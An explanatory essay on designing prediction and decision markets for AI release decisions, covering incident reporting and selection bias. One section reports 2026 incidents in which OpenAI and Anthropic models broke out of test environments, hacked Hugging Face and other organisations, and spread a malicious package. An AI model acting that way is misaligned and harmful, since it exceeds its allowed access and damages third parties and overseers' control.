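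Public databases avoid the secrecy but cover a wide range of incidents. The reader who argued with ProjectVictory recommended two, run by AIAAIC and the OECD. Their entries include a bomber's use of ChatGPT for planning and a warehouse robot's crushing of a man. The number of entries also depends on what journalists notice, and journalists watch famous labs most closely.

The Alder draft uses the databases, news reports and the lab's own disclosures as evidence, and leaves the decision to judges. Among the large exchanges, Kalshi has a staff member decide, while Polymarket has holders of a cryptocurrency vote, and those on the losing side forfeit money to the winners. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, describes how such a vote went wrong over a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine. Traders who would profit from a "yes" called for a vote while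 Polymarket's staff were out of the office, and won it even though an earlier vote had rejected the same claim.

Most of the disputes in the column come from genuine ambiguity. Traders bet over $100 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit, and argued about whether a particular jacket counted as a suit. Kalshi settled a market on the Oscars' audience with the first figure in *The New York Times* and kept to it after the newspaper published a higher one the next day. Polymarket defined an invasion of Venezuela as an offensive "intended to establish control" over territory, so the US raid that captured the country's president did not count. In another case, a map that Polymarket used to settle bets briefly and falsely showed a Ukrainian town in Russian hands, and Polymarket paid out on that basis.

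The sensible precautions for an AI contract are to wait for corrections, use more than one source and avoid wording that depends on intentions. Judgments about intentions can change, as Anthropic's did about its own incidents in 2026. In July, the company thought its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, and it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In a fuller assessment in September, it concluded that the models had been misaligned. A contract on "incidents caused by misalignment" that relied on Anthropic's assessments could have settled as "no" in July and "yes" in September.

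### The draft and the incidents of 2026

In the best-known case, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. KQED reports that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible.

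OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left Claude models connected to the internet during exercises they had been told were sealed off. The models broke into the systems of three organisations. In one case, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In another, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.

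| Case | Model | When it happened | When it became public | Would the draft count it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | July | 21 July | Yes |
| Anthropic, three incidents | Three Claude models, in tests that the company runs before release | April or later | 30 July | Yes |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, also in testing | January | September | Yes |
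| UK AI Security Institute's test | Claude Mythos 5 | By early August | August | Only if it broke into outside systems |

Meta also said in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The British case is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes "a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet" by a model to which the institute had deliberately given access. The draft covers Alder's models no matter who runs them, so the judges would only have to establish what the model did.

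Timing would have caused more trouble than wording. If the same contract had covered Anthropic's models from January to June 2026 and settled on 30 June, it would have paid the wrong side. On that date nothing was public, and the company itself knew of no incidents. It identified the three incidents on 24 July, and the two victims it managed to reach had not noticed them. Settling two months later would have given the right yes-or-no answer but the wrong count, because the January incident was in a batch of transcripts that the first search had missed, and Anthropic disclosed it only in September. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

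By the end of July, OpenAI had also found that more organisations were affected than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). Its technical report came out on 26 August, alongside an outside analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Alder draft allows six months for such revisions, which can leave traders' money tied up for more than a year.

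A contract limited to released models would have missed all of Anthropic's incidents. The Alder draft would count them if they fell within its six months, but they would be weak evidence about the effects of the release. Tests of Alder 5 itself would mostly take place before the decision, so incidents during those tests would count in neither branch. This is right, because a release can't cause something that has already happened. Incidents during tests of its successor would count in both branches. Incidents like those of 2026 would therefore raise both prices without changing the gap between them much.

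A contract tied to SB 53 would not have paid out even for the attack on Hugging Face. State officials said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The legal research group LawAI largely agrees. It finds that three of the law's four incident categories do not apply and that it is doubtful whether the attack fits the fourth, on deceiving the developer. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says California still has to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

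### How payouts on reports reward silence

The draft contract pays only for incidents that become public. If there are no false reports, its fair price is the chance of an incident multiplied by the chance that the incident comes to light. Suppose a careful lab has a 10% risk of an incident and a 90% chance of finding and disclosing one if it happens. Its price should be 9%. A careless lab has a 30% risk but only a 20% chance of disclosure, so its price should be 6%. A regulator who audits any lab with a price above 8% would audit the careful lab and miss the careless one.

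A careless lab can avoid reporting incidents without lying, by keeping fewer logs or not searching them. Anthropic had incidents to report only because it looked for them.

Under-reporting also distorts the gap between the prices in the two branches. Customers and victims may notice incidents once a model is on sale, but only the lab may know about incidents with a model it holds back. Suppose the true risk of an incident is 10% with a release and 8% without, and the chance that an incident is disclosed is 80% with a release and 25% without. The prices should then be 8% and 2%, so the release appears to add six percentage points of risk when it actually adds two.

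Fines for hiding incidents are small compared with what a lab has at stake. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer can be fined at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. EU regulators also try to encourage openness. The European Commission says reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A market that pays out on incident reports, and whose price can delay a release, would give labs a new reason not to report incidents.

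A sponsor could reduce this problem by having outsiders search the lab's records before the judges rule. Anthropic has agreed to something similar with METR, which is investigating the four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff. The contract would also need a rule for labs that refuse. If the operator refunded the bets, any lab with something to hide could cancel the market by refusing. A stricter rule would count refusal as an incident and pay the traders who had bet on one.

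## Whether the price shows the effect of releasing

The price can be misleading even when the contract is well drafted and the judges are honest. The lab decides whether to release the model, usually after seeing test results that traders have not. If it tends to hold back models that did badly, a release suggests that the tests went well, and sensible traders allow for this. Their price then reflects the risk from the sort of model this lab chooses to release, whereas a board deciding on one particular model wants to know how much risk the release itself would add.

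The argument has three premises. First, traders gain or lose money in the release branch only if the lab releases the model. Second, the lab's decision depends partly on something traders don't know that also affects the chance of an incident. Third, traders who ignore what the decision reveals lose money to those who take it into account. If all three hold, an accurate price includes whatever the decision reveals, and better trading can't remove the resulting distortion. Hanson accepts this, but he argues that the distortion rarely makes prices favour the wrong option, and he thinks sponsors can avoid it in practice.

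### A model that may be flawed

In this invented example, the contract covers serious incidents with any company's models. Outsiders know all the figures below, but only the lab has test results that help show which kind of model it has built. A flaw is bad news even if the lab holds the model back, because rivals who train in similar ways may have the same flaw.

| | Sound model | Flawed model |
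|---|---|---|
| Chance that the new model is of this kind | 70% | 30% |
| Risk of an incident if the lab releases it | 4% | 30% |
| Risk of an incident if the lab holds it | 3% | 12% |
| Chance that the lab releases it | 90% | 20% |

It is easiest to count what would happen with 10,000 such models, of which 7,000 would be sound and 3,000 flawed:

| | Models | Incidents | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, sound | 6,300 | 252 | 4% |
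| Released, flawed | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| **All released** | **6,900** | **432** | **6.3%** |
| Held, sound | 700 | 21 | 3% |
| Held, flawed | 2,400 | 288 | 12% |
| **All held** | **3,100** | **309** | **10.0%** |

The correct prices are therefore 6.3% in the release branch and 10.0% in the hold branch. Anyone who interpreted the gap as the effect of releasing would conclude that releasing makes an incident less likely.

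To find the real effect, suppose someone released all 10,000 models without looking at any tests. The sound ones would lead to 280 incidents and the flawed ones to 900, a total of 1,180, or 11.8%. Holding all of them would lead to 210 + 360 = 570 incidents, or 5.7%. Releasing therefore adds 6.1 percentage points of risk, even though the prices make it look safer than holding.

In symbols, the two figures for a release are:

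P(incident | release) = 0.04 × 0.913 + 0.30 × 0.087 = 6.3%

P(incident | do(release)) = 0.04 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 11.8%

The risks, 4% and 30%, are the same in both lines. Only the weights differ, because 8.7% of the models this lab releases are flawed, compared with 30% of all its models. Of the models it holds back, 77% are flawed. Releasing a model is riskier than holding it whether the model is sound or flawed, yet the release price is lower. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

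Traders can't make money by correcting the price. A trader who paid 11.8 cents per contract in the release branch would collect an average of 6.3 cents when the bets counted, for an average loss of 5.5 cents on each contract.

### If the lab acts on the price

These prices are right only while the lab screens its models as strictly as before. Suppose the directors see prices of 6.3% and 10.0%, decide that their safety team is too cautious, and start releasing 60% of flawed models instead of 20%. Out of 10,000 models, the lab now releases 6,300 sound ones, with 252 incidents, and 1,800 flawed ones, with 540. The risk after a release rises from 6.3% to 792 / 8,100, or 9.8%, because the low price depended on the stricter screening.

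The next table varies only the screening. The lab releases 90% of sound models in every case, and the real effect of releasing is always 6.1 points.

| Share of flawed models released | Correct release price | Correct hold price | Gap between the prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 10.3% | −6.3 points |
| 20% | 6.3% | 10.0% | −3.7 points |
| 60% | 9.8% | 8.7% | +1.1 points |
| 90% | 11.8% | 5.7% | +6.1 points |

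The gap becomes more misleading as the lab gets better at catching flaws. It is correct only in the last row, where the lab is as likely to release a flawed model as a sound one.

Even if traders foresee how the lab will react to the price, there may be no correct price. Suppose everyone knows that the lab will relax its screening if the release price is below 8% and keep it strict otherwise. If the real risk after a release is 9.8% with relaxed screening and 6.3% with strict screening, any price below 8% will be too low and any other price will be too high. If the lab instead relaxed its screening gradually as the price fell, traders could settle on a consistent price between 6.3% and 9.8%, though it would still be a conditional probability and not a causal one. Researchers call predictions that influence what they predict "performative". *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda on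 mechanisms that resemble prediction markets, discusses performative predictions separately from decision markets, but a release market could easily involve both.

### How critics developed the objection

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) shows that the problem can arise without any secrets. In its example, Americans use a market to judge whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. There are seven equally likely states of the world, and everyone knows what happens in each. Clinton wins in three of them, one of which includes an attack. Bush wins in four, one of which includes an attack. The probability of an attack is therefore 1/3 conditional on Clinton winning and 1/4 conditional on Bush winning, which favours Bush. But changing the winner would not affect whether an attack happens in any of the seven states, so the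 causal probability is 2/7 for both candidates.

The two sets of figures differ because Kim Jong Un may be overthrown, which would affect both the election and the chance of an attack. A commenter asked when people would learn whether he had been overthrown, and Anders_H replied that the bias comes from events that happen after the trading but before the decision. For a lab, such an event could be a safety test it hasn't run yet. The price can be biased even when a lab publishes every result it has, if the lab will know more by the time it decides.

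In *Futarchy implements evidential decision theory* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld linked the objection to a long dispute in philosophy. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome, and causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. Oesterheld's example was Newcomb's problem, according to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026), an essay that attacks Hanson's proposal. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take a second box as well, which contains $1,000. People who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Bets on the winnings, conditional on each choice, would be priced near those averages and so favour taking one box. But the money is already in place,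 so taking the second box as well always adds $1,000.

A release market can mislead people on either side of this dispute. An evidential decision theorist inside the lab who had read the test results would use the risks for a sound or a flawed model, not the average over everything the lab releases. The mistake is to act on the traders' evidence when better evidence is available, and a lab can make a similar mistake without a market. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) showed that a decision maker who learns this way ends up following evidential decision theory. A board reviewing the lab's record in the example would find incidents after 6.3% of releases and 10.0% of holds, and might conclude that releasing was safer.

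Anders_H also compared the problem to confounding in epidemiology, where a common cause makes one thing look like the effect of another. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, argues at greater length that conditional prices have the same weakness as observational studies, which record what people do without assigning anyone to do it. In one play-money market it examines, the implied chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 was 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it did not. The obvious explanation is that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft. But a declaration would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and such leaders might take other dangerous steps, such as sending tanks.

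Dynomight also gives an example that closely resembles a lab's safety review. A blogger considers appeals from banned commenters, and an assistant passes on only those with at least an 80% chance of success. Traders bet on whether an appeal will succeed if the blogger reads it. If the assistant's estimates are good, even a hopeless appeal should trade at 80% or more, because the blogger will read it only if the assistant gives it at least that chance. Likewise, if a lab released only models whose risk it put below 5%, and its estimates were reliable, every release price should be below 5%, however dangerous its average model was. A reader of the post pointed out that this fails if traders know something the assistant doesn't. Outside traders who knew of a danger the lab had missed could therefore push the price above 5%.

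In 2025, Dynomight drew attention to a test with actual traders, in an account that Hanson quotes. Bolton Bailey, who also argued for joint contracts, set up markets on two coins. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B was a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always landed heads and a 41% chance that it always landed tails. Bailey would reveal which kind it was a day before trading closed, then flip whichever coin had the higher price and refund bets on the other. Before the announcement, traders bid coin B well above coin A, although they knew it was slightly less likely to land heads, because they expected their money back if it turned out to be the tails coin. The prices corrected after the announcement. This shows that ordinary traders understand the incentive, at least when the market is designed to make it obvious.

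### Hanson's reply

Hanson says he has discussed this problem since a talk on 12 October 1999. He calls it decision selection bias and says it arises when the market sets a price, new information comes out, and someone then uses that information to decide. He agrees that both of Dynomight's coin markets give badly biased prices, and he advises avoiding this sequence.

The other coin market has no fixed timetable. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the organiser settles the market immediately, and an equal chance that they reveal what coin B is. Coin B's fair price before either event is about 74 cents, so if the organiser settles the market before revealing coin B, the worse coin wins. Hanson proposes opening a fresh market just before each possible moment of decision, with three options: coin A, coin B, or wait. A lab that might release a model at any time could do the same each month,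 with "release now" and "wait" as the options. The Alder draft is already similar, since its release branch covers a single week in March.

A diagram in Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* shows how bad the problem can get. A company's board is deciding whether to dump its chief executive. The horizontal axis is the value of the company's shares if the board dumps the chief executive, and the vertical axis is their value if it doesn't. Traders know only that the true pair of values lies inside an oval, with every point equally likely. The board knows the exact point and picks the better option. Traders therefore set the "dump" price by averaging over the part of the oval where dumping is better, and the "keep" price by averaging over the rest. These two prices mark an "apparent center", which can lie on the other side of the line of equal value from the oval's true centre. The prices can then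 favour dumping when keeping is better on average, or the reverse.

Three equally likely cases, with invented share prices, are enough to produce the same result:

| | Value if dumped | Value if kept | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | $100 | $90 | Dumps |
| Case 2 | $100 | $90 | Dumps |
| Case 3 | $110 | $120 | Keeps |
| **Average over all cases** | **$103** | **$100** | |
| **Market price** | **$100** | **$120** | |

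The market prices favour keeping the chief executive, but someone who had to choose without knowing which case applied should choose dismissal. The board always makes the right choice, so it doesn't need the market. But the prices would mislead an outsider, such as a large shareholder, who took them as advice. In AI, those outsiders would include regulators and any directors who rely on what executives tell them, and they have the most to gain from an independent estimate.

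Hanson argues that such cases are rare. He chose this oval as a worst case, and *Decision Selection Bias* shows many other ovals in which the problem does not appear. In earlier slides, he defines the problem as prices that give advice contrary to the traders' own information. By that definition, the problem also arises in the sound-or-flawed example only with fairly particular numbers. The ranking is wrong only if the risk from holding a flawed model is above about 7%. If that risk were 3%, the same as for a sound model, the prices would be 6.3% and 3.0%, and the ranking would be right.

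But the prices would still understate the risk that a release adds, showing 3.3 points instead of 8.8. This matters because a board has to weigh the added risk against the benefits of releasing. The number of harmless ovals is also weak evidence of how often real decisions go wrong. This bias is especially likely in release decisions, because a lab's safety review exists to find out about the same risks that traders are trying to price.

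There is little evidence from practice. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* points to markets that Ford ran in the mid-2000s on whether customers would like a new car feature if Ford tested it with them. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied these markets and found that low and middling prices were much too optimistic. According to the essay, traders probably reasoned that any feature Ford tested must have some merit, but it calls this evidence circumstantial. The data may also be wrong about some features that were never shown to customers. They implied that bets on those features settled at zero, but Ford may have cancelled the bets instead. Hanson says theory can answer only part of the question, and he writes in *Decision Selection Bias* that he hopes to run laboratory experiments soon.

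### Which remedies a lab could adopt

Hanson recommended in 2006 that people with access to the decision maker's information be allowed to trade, and that the decision maker announce the timing of a decision just before making it. *Decision Selection Bias* adds that the decision maker could reveal that information directly.

Full disclosure would solve the problem in the example. If the lab published results showing that the model was sound, the prices would be 4% and 3%. If the results showed a flaw, they would be 30% and 12%. Traders would then learn nothing more about the risk from the lab's decision. But a lab has good reasons not to publish everything. Details of how a model breaks into computer systems would help attackers, and training methods are trade secrets.

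Partial disclosure may not be enough. Suppose the lab publishes one test that catches two-thirds of flawed models and never raises a false alarm, but still uses all its private results to decide. If the model passes, the chance that it is flawed falls from 30% to 12.5%. The correct prices are then 4.8% for a release and 7.8% for a hold, but the causal figures are 7.3% and 4.1%, so the prices still rank the two options wrongly. Whether disclosure is enough depends on whether it includes the information the lab uses to decide.

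The evaluators that Abaluck proposes could help here. An evaluator that had seen everything the lab's leaders saw would learn little from their decision, and traders could use its forecasts without seeing the lab's private records.

Trading by the lab's own employees would also bring the lab's information into the price, and a lab could start with an internal market like the ones Abaluck suggests. But a strict safety review reduces the reward for trading on that information. An employee who knows that the model is flawed can buy release contracts worth 30 cents for 6.3 cents, and gains almost 24 cents on each if the model is released. Since the lab releases only 20% of flawed models and the employee gets a refund otherwise, the expected gain is less than 5 cents. Employees might also be wary of betting against their own company's product.

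The easiest remedy to adopt is announcing the time of the decision in advance. A board could publish the date of its meeting and look only at prices from the last few hours before it. *Decision Selection Bias* also suggests paying more for information just before that period, so that traders don't hold it back. Announcing the time removes the bias that comes from future test results, but not the bias from results the lab already has. It also works only if the lab learns nothing important between the end of trading and the decision, and no responsible lab could promise to ignore an alarming result that arrived overnight. The operator could refund both branches whenever new results arrived in that gap, and then open a new market. Both prices would then be conditional on no new results arriving, so the comparison would remain fair.

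A sponsor could also try to correct the bias by splitting the market. Anders_H describes running a separate market for each state of the hidden factor and weighting the results. In the sound-or-flawed example, an outside laboratory could test the model and seal its verdict until after the decision. Traders would bet on the verdict, on incidents after the release of a sound model, and on incidents after the release of a flawed one. Weighting the 4% for a sound model by 0.7 and the 30% for a flawed one by 0.3 gives the causal figure of 11.8%.

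Anders_H doubts that this is practical, because people may disagree about which factors matter and because the number of markets grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no factors would need 2,048 conditional markets. Dynomight dislikes the idea too. The sponsor would have to include every factor that influences both the decision and the outcome, and leave out any that result from the decision. A single sealed verdict on the most important safety test might still be worthwhile, since it would need only four conditional markets and one on the verdict.

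### When the price is right, and how to read a biased one

The conditional and causal probabilities are the same when the decision reveals nothing new about the risk. In Dynomight's causal terms, the outcome must not influence the decision, and no hidden factor may influence both. The dates in the Alder contract prevent the outcome from influencing the decision, because only incidents after the release window count, but they don't rule out hidden factors. The decision could still reveal nothing new if the lab had published everything relevant, or if it decided at random or for reasons unrelated to risk, such as a shortage of computing power.

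The two figures are also close when traders are fairly sure about the model. If they thought there was a 97% chance that the model was sound, the release price in the example would be 4.2% and the causal figure 4.8%. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* finds in a simple formal model that the bias is greatest when traders are most uncertain. This is a problem for Hanson, because people most need a market when they are uncertain.

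Even a badly biased price is useful to people who have no say in the decision. An insurer who knows only that the lab has released its model should use 6.3%, the conditional probability, because the insurer is trying to predict what will happen after this lab's choice. The prices also give a good overall forecast. With a 69% chance of release, the total risk of an incident is 0.69 × 6.3% + 0.31 × 10.0%, or 7.4%.

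A regulator can at least put bounds on the effect of a release. In the 69% of cases where the lab would release the model anyway, ordering a release changes nothing, and the chance that the lab releases the model and an incident follows is 4.3%. In the other 31%, nobody will see what a release would have done, and an incident could have followed in none of those cases or all of them. The causal risk of releasing could therefore be anywhere from 4.3% to 35.3%. By the same reasoning, the causal risk of holding is between 3.1% and 72.1%.

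If the regulator is confident that the lab mostly holds back its more dangerous models, the limits become narrower. The release price is then too low and the hold price too high, so releasing carries a risk of at least 6.3% and holding a risk of at most 10.0%. A release could therefore lower the risk by as much as 3.7 points or raise it by as much as 32.2. These prices are not good evidence that a release is safe. If the release price were higher than the hold price, the regulator could conclude that a release would add at least as much risk as the gap between them.

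This reasoning fails if a release is bad news about the lab. Traders might take it as a sign that executives had overruled their safety staff to keep up with a competitor, and expect the same executives to be careless with their other models. The release price would then reflect the risk of incidents that holding back this model would not prevent, and the gap could be too large instead of too small. A regulator would need to know how the lab makes its decisions to tell which way to correct the price.

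## Letting the price decide, and choosing at random to correct it

In the sound-or-flawed example, the prices were misleading because the lab's decision reflected test results that traders had not seen. The lab could try to fix this by promising to follow the prices, for instance by releasing the model only if the release price is no more than five points above the hold price. Its test results could then affect the decision only if someone traded on them. *Decision Selection Bias* favours this kind of arrangement, in which the market decides directly or the decision makers trade in it.

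A release would still reveal where the price ended up. Someone who bets on Monday doesn't know Friday's price, which will reflect whatever other traders learn in between. Dynomight argues that this is enough to bring the bias back.

### Paying more for the worse coin

Dynomight's argument starts with a bent coin that a trader thinks has a 40% chance of landing heads. A contract that pays $1 on heads is worth 40 cents to that trader. The seller then adds a condition that a machine will scan the coin, and the trader will get a refund unless the scan shows that heads is more likely than tails. Suppose the coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads. The bet then counts only if the chance is 60%, so the contract is worth 60 cents.

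In the last step, a market replaces the scanner, and the bet counts only if the price ends above 50 cents. Traders make mistakes, so suppose the price ends above 50 cents for 70% of the better coins and 30% of the worse ones. The contract is then worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 cents. That is less than with the scanner, but more than the trader's honest estimate of 40 cents.

Bailey's two coins show how this can put the options in the wrong order. Bailey would flip whichever had the higher price: coin A, with a 60% chance of heads, or coin B, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The argument holds even without the announcement Bailey made before trading closed, as long as there is some chance that other traders will find out which way coin B lands. If they discover that it always lands heads, they will keep its price above A's and the bet will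 pay. If they discover that it always lands tails, they will sell until its price falls below A's, and anyone who bought B earlier will get a refund.

Call the chance that they find out *r*, and assume that B stays on top if they don't. A contract on B is then worth

0.59 / (0.59 + 0.41 × (1 − *r*))

This comes to 59 cents if nobody can find out, 61.5 cents if *r* is 10%, and $1 if discovery is certain. Once *r* exceeds about 4%, a contract on B is worth more than one on A, even though A is the better coin to flip.

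### The trader who tips the decision

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares replied that this reasoning fails for the trader whose bid tips the decision. For example, suppose an organiser will flip any coin priced above 50 cents. Five minutes before the market closes, a trader who thinks a coin has a 40% chance of heads accidentally buys so many contracts that the price jumps from 40 to 51 cents. The trader should sell, not conclude that somebody has discovered that the coin is good, because the price rose only through the trader's own mistake. In general, people who push an option into first place learn nothing from seeing it there, so they should do it only if they believe it is the best option.

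Another reader asked what would happen if every trader had the same information and followed Dynomight's logic. They would all buy B hoping that someone else was investigating, but nobody would be, so they would pay more than 59 cents for a 59% chance. The overpricing can last only while traders have good reason to think that others know more or soon will.

Soares accepts that the price of an unlikely option can be badly wrong. In his example, traders bet on treatments for a cancer patient. There is a 1% chance that scans will show amputating the left leg to be the best treatment, and otherwise it is a terrible one. Before the scans, buying contracts on amputation carries little risk, because the doctors will almost certainly choose something else and the buyer will get a refund. The price therefore reflects the rare case in which amputation works. The market may still pick the right treatment,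 but the amputation price is not a reliable estimate of the chance that amputation would cure this patient.

This would only partly fix a release market, because a board needs to know how much risk a release adds as well as which option is safer. A rule with a threshold makes better use of Soares's point. If the lab will hold the model when the gap exceeds five points, a trader whose bid would move the gap across that line has to consider which side the real gap is on. A reading far from that line, such as one point or twelve, is a less reliable estimate of the gap's size.

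Dynomight agrees that the last trader before the close has a reason to be honest if they know nobody will trade after them. But if only the last trades are honest, people may wait until the final seconds to trade, leaving the market little time to combine what they know. The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests, because Soares is right about the trader at the tipping point and Dynomight is right about prices that people read while others still have something to discover.

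### The coin market and the option to wait

In Bailey's play-money market on Manifold, coin B rose to about 90 cents. That price would have been fair if traders saw a 14% chance that the market would choose the wrong coin even after the announcement. Another user opened derivative markets on the two coins to try to remove the discrepancy, but it persisted.

Markets that decide did better in a later contest on Manifold. Traders played a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, with the highest-priced option as their move in each round, and won 4–3. Tumbles had fixed each move before trading began and could place misleading bets until 12 hours before the close. This is weak evidence, because traders with no skill would win about half of such matches.

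Hanson's remedy is to add "wait" as an option, so that no information arrives between the price and the decision. Suppose the organiser can flip a coin now or wait, and that waiting gives an even chance of learning what coin B is before having to choose. An organiser who learns this will flip B if it always lands heads and A if it doesn't, so the chance of heads is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or 83.6%. An organiser who learns nothing will flip A, for a 60% chance. Waiting therefore gives a 71.8% chance of heads, the average of the two. Today's prices should be about 60 cents for A, 59 cents for B and 72 cents for waiting. The possibility of learning that B always lands heads now raises the price of waiting instead of the price of B.

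The fix is harder to apply to a release. Waiting for more test results will usually lower the chance of an incident, so if the contract prices only harm, waiting will look better every month. The decision rule has to account for the drawbacks of delay, which is another reason to act on a threshold instead of taking the safer option.

### The Bronze Bull

The essay *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that a market in charge of a decision can create the bias by itself, without a trick coin or a secretive decision maker. Suppose someone proposes a bronze bull in Times Square, costing half a billion dollars, that would slightly reduce national welfare. If traders believe that the market approves such extravagant projects only when the economy is strong, they will treat approval as good news about the economy. Contracts on national welfare are then worth more if the market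 approves the bull, and their higher price gets it approved.

The essay calls this belief a superstition. The belief is true only because traders act on it, but a trader who ignores it loses money. Economists call this kind of outcome a sunspot equilibrium, because the shared belief could be about anything, even sunspots.

If the bull has the same effect in good and bad times, the essay's formula for the gap between the two prices is

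gap = (*W*<sub>G</sub> − *W*<sub>B</sub>) × [P(G | approve) − P(G | reject)] + τ

Here *W*<sub>G</sub> and *W*<sub>B</sub> are welfare in good and bad times, G means that times are good, and τ is the bull's real effect. The part before τ is what approval reveals about the economy.

Say that good and bad times are equally likely, and that the market approves the bull in 80% of good times and 20% of bad ones. Of 100 cases, 50 are good and 50 bad. The market approves the bull in 40 of the good cases and 10 of the bad ones, so 80% of approvals come in good times, compared with 20% of rejections. If welfare is 0.5 higher in good times and the bull lowers it by 0.1, the gap is

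0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.1 = +0.20

The prices show a gain of 0.20 from a statue that causes a loss of 0.10.

A release market could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the world's computer systems are equally likely to be well or badly defended. The risk of an incident is 5% if they are well defended and 15% if they are badly defended, and releasing the model adds two percentage points in either case. If traders expect the market to approve the release 80% of the time when defenses are good and 20% of the time when they are bad, the release price is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 + 2 = 9%. The hold price is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 13%, so releasing the model appears to lower the risk by four points, even though it raises it by two.

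The same mechanism can lead a market to reject a good policy. The essay's example is an economic bailout, which would help but which traders take as a sign that a crisis is coming. Traders could interpret an emergency pause in AI development the same way.

The weak point is the 80% figure, which is assumed rather than derived from how people trade. If all traders knew by the close whether times were good, they would price the bull at a loss of 0.1 in both good times and bad, and the market would always reject it. The superstition survives only if traders learn something about the economy from the final price that they didn't know when they bet. Soares's argument also counts against the superstition, since whoever pushes the bull into first place can't treat its position as news about the economy. The danger is therefore greatest when the rule uses an average price over several weeks, and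 smaller when traders can see the price and revise their bets until the end. The Bronze Bull is a good reason not to trust a promise to follow the price, but it doesn't establish that prices would normally be this misleading.

### Whether traders have a reason to be honest

Computer scientists have studied a separate problem: a forecaster who knows the right probabilities may still earn more by reporting false ones. In their models, a sponsor pays each forecaster for improving the market's current estimate and charges them for making it worse.

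In a hypothetical release market, the sponsor pays $1 million times the improvement in the Brier score, and the lab chooses whichever option has the lower estimated chance of an incident. The current estimates are 10% for a release and 4% for a hold, but a forecaster believes the right figures are 6% and 4%. If the forecaster honestly corrects the release estimate to 6%, the lab still holds the model, so the correction never counts and the forecaster earns nothing. If the forecaster also falsely raises the hold estimate to 7%, the lab releases the model, even though the forecaster believes a release is riskier. The correction from 10% to 6% then earns $1 million × 0.04², or $1,600 on average, and the sponsor cancels the false estimate because the lab didn't hold the model.

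Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give a similar example in which a manager has to hire one of two software developers. They credit the first formal treatment to Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can give every forecaster in the market an incentive to be honest. *Carroll Mechanisms* cites this result as a reason that using markets to make real decisions "appears to be a hard problem".

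Chen and colleagues extend the result to every decision rule that can give an option zero probability of being chosen. Their proof considers two forecasters who disagree only about what would happen if the lab released the model. If the lab is certain not to release it, the forecasters' predictions about a release don't affect their payments, so neither earns more by telling the truth.

Their remedy is to give every option some chance, whatever the forecasts are, and to divide each payment by the chance of the option chosen. If *d* is the chance of an option and *s* is the usual payment for a forecast about it, the expected payment is

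*d* × (*s* / *d*) = *s*

The chance that an option is chosen cancels out of the forecaster's average payment, so a forecaster gains nothing by influencing the decision. If the lab in the example takes the safer-looking option 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time, an honest forecaster has a 5% chance of being paid for correcting the release estimate, but the payment is 20 times as large, so the average is still $1,600. Lying by raising the hold estimate from 4% to 7% costs the forecaster $1 million × 0.03², or $900, on average, which leaves $700 instead of $1,600.

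The guarantee covers only a forecaster who treats each report as the last one. Someone who plans to trade again might still mislead others first and profit from their mistakes later. Chen and colleagues also assume that forecasters care only about the market's payments, but a lab's employees, investors and competitors all have a stake in whether it releases a model.

The sponsor also needs enough money to cover the larger payments in the worst case, even though the expected cost stays the same. A market that could lose $100,000 on the release branch under ordinary rules could lose $2 million if the chance of that branch is 5%, and $10 million if it is 1%. A fixed budget therefore sets a minimum amount of randomness. With $2 million, this sponsor can't let the chance of a release fall below 5%.

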